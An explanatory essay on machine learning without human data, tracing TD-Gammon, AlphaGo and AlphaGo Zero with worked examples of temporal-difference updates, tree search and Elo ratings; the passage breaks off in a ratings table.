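# Training without human data, from TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

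## What human data does in training, and what it means to remove it

Many machine-learning systems learn from human data, meaning records of what people did or wrote, such as games between experts, worked solutions and web pages. Several times since the late 1980s, researchers have built such a system and then a related one that learned partly or wholly by trial and error. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program Neurogammon learned from expert games, and a few years later his TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, made the same change in Go when it followed AlphaGo (2016) with AlphaGo Zero (2017). It then built AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and MuZero, which plays Atari video games as well. DeepMind used human games again for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In January 2025 the Chinese company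 DeepSeek released two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do this without worked examples of reasoning, but the developers used some to train DeepSeek-R1.

Human data served several purposes in these systems, and removing it means finding another way to serve each one. It provided judgments of positions and suggested moves. It got systems past the early stage of learning, when random behaviour earns no reward. In cooperative games, it provided the conventions that players share. In language models, it kept written reasoning readable and supplied the problems to work on.

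### Learning from people and learning from results

A small game shows the difference. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With four counters left, taking one is right, because the opponent must then leave one or two, which the first player can take to win. Taking two is a mistake, because a competent opponent will take the remaining two.

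A policy is the part of a program that gives each possible action a probability, here perhaps 50% for each move. A value function estimates the final outcome from the current position, which with correct play is a win for the player to move from four counters and a loss from three. Imitation learning is supervised training to predict what a person did in the same situation. If 70 of 100 recorded players took two from a heap of four, the trained policy gives that move a probability of about 70%, even though it is a mistake.

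Reinforcement learning does without such records. The program tries moves, receives a reward (say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and makes the moves that led to higher reward more likely. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) contrasts this with supervised learning, which needs a teacher signal that gives the correct output for every input. In reinforcement learning, the program gets only a score, often long after the move that earned it, and must work out which moves contributed to it.

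In self-play, the program's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. The program can begin tabula rasa, with random weights and no human examples. In the heap game, if both sides choose at random, taking one from four wins 75% of the time and taking two wins 50%, so even random play provides evidence for the better move. The program shifts its policy towards that move for both players, and they play slightly better in the next batch of games. Once the program has also learned to take both counters when two remain, taking two from four always loses.

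Tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move, would solve this game at once. Go has far too many continuations to examine, so a program needs a policy to narrow the search and a value function to judge the positions where the search stops. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, gave AlphaGo separate neural networks for the two tasks.

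The heap game makes self-play look easier than it often is, because the game always ends within a few moves and so random players always get a reward. A random player of StarCraft II, or a program that answers a mathematics problem with random words, could go on almost indefinitely without earning one.

### The Elo scale

Comparisons of game programs mostly rest on Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two ratings predicts the share of games won. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share for A is

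P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, round the 200-point figure to 75%. (The formula they print has the number e in place of 10, which would give only 62%. The stated 75% fits base 10, so this looks like a slip of notation.)

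Only the gaps between ratings matter, and they depend on who played whom. Silver and colleagues included the matches against human champions in their calculation because self-play alone gave unrealistically high ratings. Draws have the opposite effect in high-level chess, where they are so common that they shrink the gaps between strong programs.

### The routes by which human knowledge enters

Human data enters training most visibly as example moves and texts. Tesauro and Sejnowski, in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained networks on sample positions that a human expert had evaluated, and Neurogammon later learned from recorded expert games. But Neurogammon also had hand-made input features. Besides the number of checkers at each location, it received a few pre-computed quantities that encoded expert concepts. Such a feature might measure the strength of a blockade.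 TD-Gammon learned from its own games instead. Tesauro calls his first experiments with it, which used the raw board alone, "completely knowledge-free", but from version 1.0 onwards it had Neurogammon's features as well. The program that played the world's leading players had trained on no human games, but some of its inputs were still based on expert concepts.

The rules are human knowledge too. Silver and colleagues list what AlphaGo Zero had: the exact rules, including the legal moves in each position; a scoring convention; a network shaped to the grid of the board; and the fact that Go's rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) identifies three things such programs use the rules to determine during search: what position follows a move, which moves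 are legal, and when the game is over. In MuZero a learned model replaced all three uses. Training still relied on the rules, because the environment supplied the legal moves in the actual board position and the result of the game.

People also have to decide what counts as success. The rules of Go nearly settle this. AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring because the scoring systems people use are not well defined when a game stops before the players have resolved their boundaries. AlphaZero's developers declared over-long games of chess and shogi drawn. People have much more to decide for a language model. A rule or program can compute a verifiable reward by checking a final answer or running a test, but only for questions with checkable answers, and people select those questions. A board game needs no such selection because every game begins from the same starting position and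 play against an opponent produces the later ones.

The last route for human data is pretraining text, which only the language models used. A base model is trained only to continue text, but it has already learned from explanations, arguments and worked mathematics before reinforcement learning begins.

| System | Example moves or texts | Hand-made input features | Rules or simulator | Reward | Problems | Pretraining text |
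|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon | Expert games | Yes | Legal moves | None; learned from examples | Positions from expert games | No |
| TD-Gammon | None | None at first; Neurogammon's from version 1.0 | In play; in search from version 2.0 | Game result, with double wins | Full games | No |
| AlphaGo | Amateur and professional games | Yes | In play and search | Win or loss | Full games, positions from human games | No |
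| AlphaGo Zero | None | None, but board symmetry | In play and search | Win or loss | Full games | No |
| AlphaZero | None | None beyond what the rules define | In play and search | Win, draw or loss | Full games | No |
| MuZero | None | None beyond board or screen history | In play, not inside the search | Game result or Atari points | Full games | No |
| AlphaStar | Human replays | Lists of units; strategy summaries from replays | In play; no search | Win or loss, plus bonuses for following human strategies | Full matches | No |
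| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No worked reasoning after pretraining | None; reads text | Programs check answers | Correct answer and format | Questions selected by developers | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Example reasoning and answers | None; reads text | Programs check answers | As R1-Zero, plus language consistency and models of human preference | Selected questions and general requests | Yes |

The meaning of "zero" has changed from system to system. In AlphaGo Zero it meant training without human games or expert features, though the developers kept the rules and symmetries of Go. AlphaZero dropped the symmetries because chess and shogi lack them, and its developers stopped tuning the search separately for each game, except for one exploration noise setting. MuZero removed the rules from the search. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "zero" refers to only one stage of training. The developers left out worked examples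 of reasoning but kept the pretraining on human text, so the model would not qualify as "zero" by AlphaGo Zero's standard.

### A ceiling or a head start

Silver and colleagues write that data from human experts "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". They cite a 1984 book on building expert systems, which are programs made largely of hand-written rules, so the citation is hardly evidence about neural networks. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) drop the "may" and call the method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Tesauro had offered a reason for the claim two decades earlier. Backgammon and Othello experts had come to reject beliefs they once held almost unanimously, and a program that copied them before they changed their minds would have copied the errors.

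Starting from human data does not limit a system to human level. In the heap game, an imitator picks up the errors that most people share, but not necessarily those that only some people make. If only 30 of the 100 players had taken two from four, a program that always made the most common move would have got that position right every time and outplayed many of the people it learned from. A system can also go beyond imitation. AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict expert moves and then improved by reinforcement learning, and in 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The remaining ceiling claim, that a system which begins with human games ends up weaker than one that never saw any, is narrower and harder to test.

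The rival claim is that human data only gives a head start, so a learner without it takes longer but reaches the same strength. The two learning curves would then meet, rather than cross and stay apart as they would if human data limited a learner's final strength. Silver and colleagues conclude that self-play needs "just a few more hours" of training than imitation and then does much better. But their experiment compared self-play with imitation alone, on the same kind of network, and did not test a system that imitates first and then plays itself. Comparing AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero does not settle the question either, because the network, the inputs and the search all changed along with the data.

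Neither claim applies to a task in which a learner that starts out acting randomly never earns a reward. Without human data, that learner would not improve, so there would be no second learning curve to compare.

### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the most general version of the ceiling claim. Richard Sutton, who developed the temporal-difference methods that TD-Gammon used, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have done far better than methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers plan as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and search and learning overtake other methods because they can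 use it. Both claims about human data have a parallel in his account of built-in knowledge, which "always helps in the short term" but in the long run "plateaus and even inhibits further progress".

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

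These cases, however, are about built-in knowledge, which is different from human data. Modern speech recognisers learn from huge training sets that contain recordings of people talking. A language model pretrained on web text could likewise count as a victory for general methods, even though nearly all of that text comes from people. The essay therefore supports throwing out hand-made features more directly than throwing out recorded games. Its argument also relies on cases that Sutton picked, without a controlled comparison among them.

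The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the human work has moved rather than gone away. His main example is the networks behind the success of image labelling, whose front end people designed so that an object counts as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. The systems performed worse where designers left something out. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, an error no person makes, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks argues that collecting and labelling enough images to teach the network about colour would be "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly. He also objects to the money and electricity needed to learn everything from data, and wants to count all the resources a solution uses, including human ingenuity.

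Some of Brooks's criticism applies to the game programs. AlphaGo Zero's network design came from image recognition, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, acknowledge that the rules of Go suit it unusually well. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, which supports Brooks's point about cost. But his complaint about labelled training sets doesn't apply to self-play, where the rules and the program's own games supply the labels. With few changes, the design people had worked out for Go also beat leading programs in chess and shogi, although its developers say it suits those games less well. Human ingenuity did move into the design of the network, as Brooks says, but that design could be reused in other games, unlike expert knowledge about king safety.

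### Two costs: legibility and human-like behaviour

Playing strength, or the share of problems solved, measures what a system gains from training without human data. The system may lose human-like behaviour, which is how closely its choices match those of people, or legibility, which is how well people can follow its moves or written reasoning. These two losses are easy to confuse.

Whether a policy resembles human play is a separate question from whether people can understand it. In the heap game, few casual players follow the rule "always leave a multiple of three", but anyone can understand it in a minute. A large network trained to predict human moves makes familiar-looking choices, but people can't understand how it makes them by reading its millions of weights.

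One measure of human-like behaviour is how often a network's top-ranked move is the one a professional played, which Silver and colleagues checked for several Go networks. A network trained on human amateur games matched 54.3% of professional moves. AlphaGo Zero's network matched 49.0% after three days of self-play, and a larger version matched 51.3% after forty. The gap is small, but the measure also reflects playing strength, because professionals usually play good moves and any strong program will often choose the same ones. Researchers can also measure human-like behaviour by pairing a cooperative program with people it has never played with and comparing the score with what it achieves alongside copies of itself.

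Measuring legibility requires tests on people. Researchers can ask experts to predict a system's next move or explain it afterwards, and see whether the experts improve with study. For a chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, they can ask readers to find the step that led to a wrong solution. Some proxies are easier to measure, such as the share of the text in one language, but a passage can be entirely in fluent English and still be impossible to follow.

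Removing human knowledge can make a system harder to understand even when its playing strength hardly changes. AlphaZero searches through real positions that a chess player could set up on a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength, but it searches through hidden states, which are lists of numbers that its network computes. Schrittwieser and colleagues required these states only to predict rewards, values and moves, so nothing in the training makes them correspond to positions a person could recognise.

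## TD-Gammon: judging positions from self-play instead of expert labels

Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained Neurogammon on expert games, and it won all five of its matches at the First Computer Olympiad in London in 1989. In *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*, Tesauro (1989) called it the first learning program to win a tournament.

Backgammon players roll dice to race fifteen checkers each around a track. Landing on a lone enemy checker (a "blot") sends it back to the start, and two or more checkers on one location (a "point") block the opponent from landing there. There are 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one more turn ahead means considering several hundred positions. Programs of the time therefore depended on judging positions well without much search.

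Tesauro trained Neurogammon to score the position after an expert's move above the positions that the other legal moves would produce. He tested it against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program about as good as the commercial ones. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), he estimated that a human beginner would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, a decent intermediate player 60% and an expert 75%. Neurogammon won 65% of its games against the program.

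### Shifting each prediction towards the next

TD-Gammon had no expert's move to copy. In the simplest version, a training game against itself went as follows:

1. The network estimates White's chance of winning from the current position.
2. The program rolls the dice, scores every position it can legally reach, and plays the move that is best for the side whose turn it is.
3. The estimate for the new position serves as the label for the old one, and the program shifts the old estimate slightly towards it.
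4. When the game ends, the result (1 if White has won, 0 if Black has) serves as the final label.

Step 3 is the temporal-difference idea. A later position is closer to the end of the game, so its estimate should be a little better informed than the one before. Tesauro points out that learning makes progress only when this is true. It may not be true after a lucky roll of the dice, which can lead to a position that reveals little about the previous one.

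The algorithm, called TD(λ), changes the network's weights w after each move by

Δw = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) × Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w P_k

Here P_t is the estimate for position t, and the learning rate α sets the size of each weight update. The gradient ∇_w P_k measures how much the estimate for position k would change if each weight rose slightly. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches, since the correction is multiplied by λ for each step into the past. Tesauro set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7.

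Suppose the network estimates White's chance of winning at 55% in the second position of a game and 65% in the third, a difference of 0.10. Suppose also that the gradient for one weight was 0.2 in the first position and 0.3 in the second. With the earlier gradient discounted by 0.7, the sum is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.0044. That change alone raises the estimate for the second position by about 0.0013 and the estimate for the first by about 0.0009. The same formula updates each of the network's several thousand weights.

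With λ = 0, only the latest estimate moves. With λ = 1, the first position receives every later correction in full, and these add up to

(P_2 − P_1) + (P_3 − P_2) + … + (z − P_f) = z − P_1

where z is the result and P_f the last estimate. Apart from the small weight changes along the way, that is the same as training the first estimate directly on the result of the game.

The trained network's estimates were often wrong by 10 percentage points, while good and bad moves typically differ by one point or less. It still chose well because the positions it compared were nearly alike and its errors on them were nearly equal. In Tesauro's example, move A wins 84.6% of the time and move B 84.0%. A network that estimates 84.2% for A and 84.3% for B picks the wrong move despite being very accurate, whereas one that estimates 71.9% and 62.1% picks the right move even though both estimates are far off.

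### Self-play against expert labels

In the first full-game experiments, the network's 198 inputs described only the number of checkers at each location and whose turn it was. Tesauro expected these experiments to provide only a baseline for judging better methods. His best network trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool and tied with Neurogammon over 10,000 games.

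He also trained networks with the same design and inputs on more than 15,000 positions from expert data. The best of these won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool and lost to the self-taught network by 45% to 55% over 10,000 games. Unlike the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, this comparison kept the network design and inputs fixed, but the amounts of data were very different. At 50 to 60 moves a game, the self-taught network's 200,000 games produced at least ten million positions. Self-play supplied far more positions than anyone could label by hand, but each expert label may still be more useful than a self-play estimate.

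Tesauro then gave the self-taught network Neurogammon's hand-made features. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, list some of the concepts involved: whether a player has a prime (a wall of blocked points), how likely the opponent is to hit a blot, and how likely a trapped checker is to escape. The new network had reached 71% against Gammontool when the 1992 paper went to press, and it was still improving slowly. Together the four results separate the effect of the training data from that of the features:

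| Share of games won against Gammontool | Raw board | With hand-made features |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from expert data | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Learned from self-play | 66.2% | 71%, still training |

In 1992, adding features based on expert concepts improved the self-taught network by about five percentage points, a third of the gap between Tesauro's intermediate player and his expert. This was almost as much as the gain from switching to self-play, which was about six or seven points with or without the features. The comparison with Neurogammon is looser because it was a complete program and didn't exactly match the other expert-trained networks.

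From version 2.0 TD-Gammon also looked ahead to the opponent's possible rolls and replies, and it trained for longer. *Backgammon Books*, an online catalogue, gives 300,000 self-play games for the program that the former world champion Bill Robertie described in a 1993 book, presumably version 1.0. The encyclopedia article *TD Gammon* gives about 1.5 million for version 2.1. Tesauro reports these results:

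| Version | Inputs | Self-play games | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-board network | Board only | 200,000 | None beyond its own legal moves | Tied with Neurogammon |
| 1.0 (1991) | Board and features | About 300,000 | None beyond its own legal moves | Lost 13 points over 51 games against Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis |
| 2.0 (1992) | Board and features | Many more than 1.0 | Opponent's next turn | Lost 7 points over 38 games against Kent Goulding, Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester and other top players |
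| 2.1 (by 1995) | Board and features | About 1.5 million | Opponent's next turn | Lost 1 point over 40 games against Robertie |

The match scores are weaker evidence of progress than they look. The average loss fell from about 0.25 of a point per game for version 1.0 to 0.03 for version 2.1, but every game is worth at least one point to one side, so the chance error in that difference is about 0.2 of a point, nearly as large as the improvement. Expert analysis is better evidence. Woolsey, then one of the top five players in the world, analyzed dozens of the program's games and concluded that its positional judgment was "far better than mine", though he could still beat it on technical points. The matches also don't show how much of this strength came from the features, because the search and the extra training were added together.

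Other programmers also got the method to work. Boyan (1992) confirmed Tesauro's self-play results in a master's thesis, and *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that at least two other programs appeared to be better than any human.

### Why backgammon suited self-play

Self-play had a poor record before TD-Gammon. Pollack and Blair write that such learners usually developed "eccentric and brittle strategies" that did badly against experts. In a game without chance, a program can play nearly the same game against itself repeatedly. Its strategy then works only in a narrow range of positions, as researchers had found in checkers and Go. According to Tesauro, the dice prevent this in backgammon by pushing the program into positions it would never have chosen.

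Backgammon games also always end, even between random players, because checkers move only forwards unless an opponent hits them. Random players may need thousands of moves to finish, but in a game that allows endless cycles they might never reach a result. DeepMind later faced a similar problem in StarCraft II and used human replays to get past it.

The third advantage is that small changes in a backgammon position usually cause small changes in the chance of winning. In chess, the value of a position under perfect play can only be a win, a draw or a loss, so moving one pawn may change it completely. Backgammon's smoother values are easier for a network to approximate. During the first few thousand games, Tesauro's network learned simple rules such as "blots are bad" and "points are good", which a weighted sum of the inputs can express. Those rules were enough to beat typical human beginners.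 The network learned only later that the value of holding a point depends on where the other checkers are.

Tesauro doubted that chess or Go would offer such an easy start, since a piece's value in those games depends so much on the pieces around it. He suggested making up for the lack of dice by adding randomness to the choice of moves or the starting positions. AlphaGo Zero later added randomness to its moves, but it also relied on tree search to find better moves than its network would choose alone.

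### The hill-climbing experiment

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University tested whether TD-Gammon succeeded partly because backgammon itself makes learning easy. They replaced temporal-difference learning with one of the crudest methods available. They started with a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero and made a copy with random noise added to the weights. The two networks played a few games. If the copy won clearly enough, the original's weights moved 5% of the way towards the copy's. The process then repeated. The program did not calculate gradients or try to predict the outcome of a game.

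After 100,000 rounds the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Ten further runs with the same settings produced only one competitive player. Pollack and Blair then changed the schedule for raising the number of wins a challenger needed, and all ten new runs succeeded. The best player from these runs won about 45%. Pollack and Blair judged this roughly equal to Tesauro's 1992 networks and concluded that temporal-difference learning gave "some advantage" but was not essential to TD-Gammon's success.

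They credited self-play and the way backgammon games unfold, rather than the learning rule. They estimated winning chances at different stages of their network's games and found that these typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other. A blunder seldom settles the game early, so later moves still affect the result and the network can learn from them. Self-play also kept the opponent at the right level. When they trained the network against fixed opponents instead, it soon had little left to learn from a weak one, and a strong one won too often at first. Using the same procedure with self-play worked better than training against any of the fixed opponents.

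Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, replied by testing his old networks against Pubeval. The one closest in size to Pollack and Blair's won 55.7% of its games, and his largest won 60.2%. He estimated that the difference between winning 56% and winning 40–45%, as their network had, was worth 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He suspected that hill-climbing had produced only a weighted sum of the inputs. Pubeval consists of two such sums, so a network that could represent anything more complicated ought to have beaten it. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best player won 41%. Its weights were still so small when it stopped improving that it behaved almost like a weighted sum.

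Tesauro's figures refute the claim that the two methods reached similar strength. But hill-climbing still produced a passable player without expert examples, which he agreed was surprising. Backgammon and self-play were together enough to get learning started, and temporal-difference learning produced a player well above the level where hill-climbing stalled.

### What experts changed

Tesauro's self-taught networks played less like a human expert than his expert-trained ones, but they won more games. On 500 test positions in which the two sides could still hit each other, the expert-trained networks agreed with the expert's choice more often. Like their teacher, they had a quieter style built on blocking, which often led them into complicated positions that they could not evaluate properly. The self-taught networks preferred running and attacking, which led to positions they had practised.

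The self-taught networks often "split" their two rearmost checkers early by moving one of them up. For 30 years, experts opening with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always "slotted" instead, moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point and risking a hit in the hope of blocking that point next turn. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured the split. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by Tesauro's account slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995. The raw-board networks already tended to split, so the idea did not depend on Neurogammon's features.

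Experts checked such judgments with rollouts. A computer plays out the game several thousand times from each candidate move, with different dice rolls, and the move with the better average result is judged stronger. Checking one decision usually took several hours of computing. If most games end with one point won or lost, the average over 5,000 games has a standard error of about 0.014 of a point. Playing more games doesn't correct a bias in the program that plays them, though, and TD-Gammon often played the rollouts used to check its own moves. Tesauro acknowledged this concern but thought it minor in practice, because experts had found that even intermediate programs gave reliable rollouts in most normal positions.

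Tournament results gave the opening split some support from outside the program, but there was no such support for TD-Gammon's choice of move in a position from the 1988 World Cup final. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made an obvious-looking play that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated a different play higher, using half the roll to bring its two rearmost checkers up to the 17 point, which experts considered an inferior defensive position. Its rollout estimated the improvement at nearly a tenth of a point, and most experts accepted the result. They also concluded that the 17 point was a much better defensive position than they had thought, a general lesson they could use without the program.

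## AlphaGo Zero: tree search in place of expert moves

TD-Gammon could score every legal move before choosing one, because a backgammon roll usually allows only about 20. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. A typical game lasts about 150 moves, and a typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead would mean examining nearly four billion positions. A Go program therefore has to choose which moves to examine as well as score them. Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had learned to judge Go positions by temporal-difference learning and self-play, much as TD-Gammon had, but Silver and colleagues write that both reached only a weak amateur level.

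AlphaGo learned which moves to examine from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned it from its own tree search.

### How AlphaGo used human games

DeepMind began by training AlphaGo to imitate human players. A policy network learned to predict the move played in each of 29.4 million positions, taken from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server. After about three weeks of training, it predicted 57.0% of moves in positions held back from training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy on games from another server. This policy predicted only 24.2% of moves, but it took two microseconds to choose a move instead of three milliseconds, so it could quickly play a game through to the end.

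They then improved a copy of the imitation network through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made all of the copy's moves in a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This signal is crude, because a won game usually contains some bad moves. Still, after a day and 1.28 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network.

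As in backgammon, the value network already learned to judge positions mostly from self-play. When the developers trained it on the human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. They then replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The imitation network still played the opening moves of the self-play games.

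During a match, tree search combined all of these parts. Whenever the search evaluated a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a single fast game that the crude policy played out from there. (Go programmers call this a rollout, though backgammon players use the word for thousands of such games.) The developers could use either the imitation network or the stronger self-play version to select moves for the search to try, and the imitation network worked better. They presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

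This version, which DeepMind later called AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol five months later, had larger networks. Its value network also learned from games that the full program played using search, and the developers repeated this process several times. They did not yet use the search to improve the policy.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

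AlphaGo Zero uses one network instead of two. The network takes as input the positions of the stones on the current board and the seven before it, and whose turn it is. For each position s, it produces a list of move probabilities p and a value v, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so both outputs are meaningless.

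To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which together take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree of positions it has already examined, using the selection rule below, until it reaches a new position.
2. The network evaluates that position. Its move probabilities become the priors P for the moves available there.
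3. The program passes the value v back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average value Q changes to include the new result.

The selection rule picks the move a with the largest

Q(s,a) + c_puct P(s,a) √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of visits to move a in position s, and the sum under the square root is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c_puct controls how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as visits to a move increase, so the average value Q matters increasingly.

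Suppose the network gives three moves priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first 100 visits have gone to them in the same proportions. With c_puct set to 1, the second term is 0.6 × 10/61 for the first move, 0.3 × 10/31 for the second and 0.1 × 10/11 for the third. All three come to between 0.09 and 0.10, so the next visit goes to whichever move has clearly the best average value. If the three were equally good, the 1,600 visits would end up split roughly 960, 480 and 160, just as the priors suggested. Suppose instead that the second move leads to better positions, and the visits end up as 300, 1,200 and 100. Dividing by 1,600 gives the search's own move probabilities, written π:

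| Move | Network's prior | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 300 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 100 | 0.06 |

The network preferred A, and the search corrected it. Those corrected probabilities take the place of the expert's move in imitation learning. The program plays the rest of the game in the same way, and the winner provides the other label: z is 1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 where that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

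l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player to move won, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. In the example, it is 1.14 with the original priors and would fall to 0.70 if the network matched the search's probabilities. The last term, in which c is a small constant (0.0001), penalises large weights.

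After an update, the network gives B a higher probability, so the next search can use its visits to look further ahead. This search produces better targets, and the cycle repeats. At first the only reliable information comes from the final scores of games between nearly random players. Every game had a final score because the developers stopped play after 722 moves at the latest and scored whatever was on the board. After three hours of training, the program greedily captured stones like a human beginner.

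The targets here are more informative than the wins and losses that trained AlphaGo's policy. The search evaluates moves position by position, so a good move can become more likely even if the game was lost. Visit counts also keep some probability on several moves (A still has 19% in the example). That may be why AlphaGo Zero could guide its search with a policy learned from self-play, while AlphaGo did better with one trained to imitate human moves, though the developers did not test this explanation.

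They also tried to stop the program from playing the same few games repeatedly. It chose the first 30 moves of each training game at random in proportion to their visits, so it would play B 75% of the time in the example. It also mixed random noise into the priors for the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that it might try moves the network had dismissed. A new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training games. An equally strong network would pass that test only about 2% of the time.

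The loop depends on exact rules for simulating moves and an unambiguous winner. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that the approach would therefore fail on "ill-structured problems" such as understanding language, which have no clear objective. DeepSeek later avoided part of this difficulty by restricting DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training to questions with checkable answers.

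### The same network trained on human games

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on KGS games for three days and used it in a similar search program. The network predicted 60.4% of moves in unseen KGS games, more than any earlier system, and predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. The program using it was much stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, because AlphaGo Zero was still moving at random, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

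In the 2017 comparison, the self-taught network matched professionals' moves less often than the imitation network but still won. The developers suggest that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". Prediction accuracy had looked like a good guide to strength in 2016, when imitation networks that predicted human moves slightly better also made AlphaGo much stronger.

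The AlphaGo Zero paper is inconsistent about which of the two networks better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the text, the human-trained network did, but in the results table it has the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-taught network. The table is probably right, because evaluating positions more accurately would help explain why the self-taught player won.

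This comparison is fairer than the match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee because the self-taught and human-trained networks had the same design, but they learned from very different amounts of data. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in three days, or about 1.6 million a day. If the human-trained network used the same KGS collection as the original AlphaGo, it learned from 160,000 games. AlphaGo Zero had probably learned from several times as many by the time it overtook the human-trained network. Tesauro's comparison of self-play with expert labels in backgammon had the same imbalance.

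The labels also differed. A human game record gives only one move for each position, so every alternative counts as equally wrong, whereas the search's probabilities distinguish a close second choice from a blunder. When training on human games, the developers also had to reduce the weight of the game result to a hundredth of its usual value to stop the network from memorising who won each game, as AlphaGo's network had. The imitation network may therefore have judged positions poorly because it had too few games, rather than because the games were played by humans. Relabelling the human positions with AlphaGo Zero's search would have separated these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

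### Match results and ratings

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, DeepMind played AlphaGo Zero against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, with two hours of thinking time for each side. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

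AlphaGo Zero used those four chips only for match play. In the same Scientific American article, Etzioni praised DeepMind for training the system on four TPUs, but self-play must have needed far more. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, DeepMind would have had to run about 1,100 games at once to finish 4.9 million in three days. A separate set of 64 graphics processors updated the network. The paper doesn't state how much hardware generated the games.

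DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep, again from random weights, for 40 days and 29 million games. It tested this version against its predecessors in a tournament at five seconds a move. They included AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
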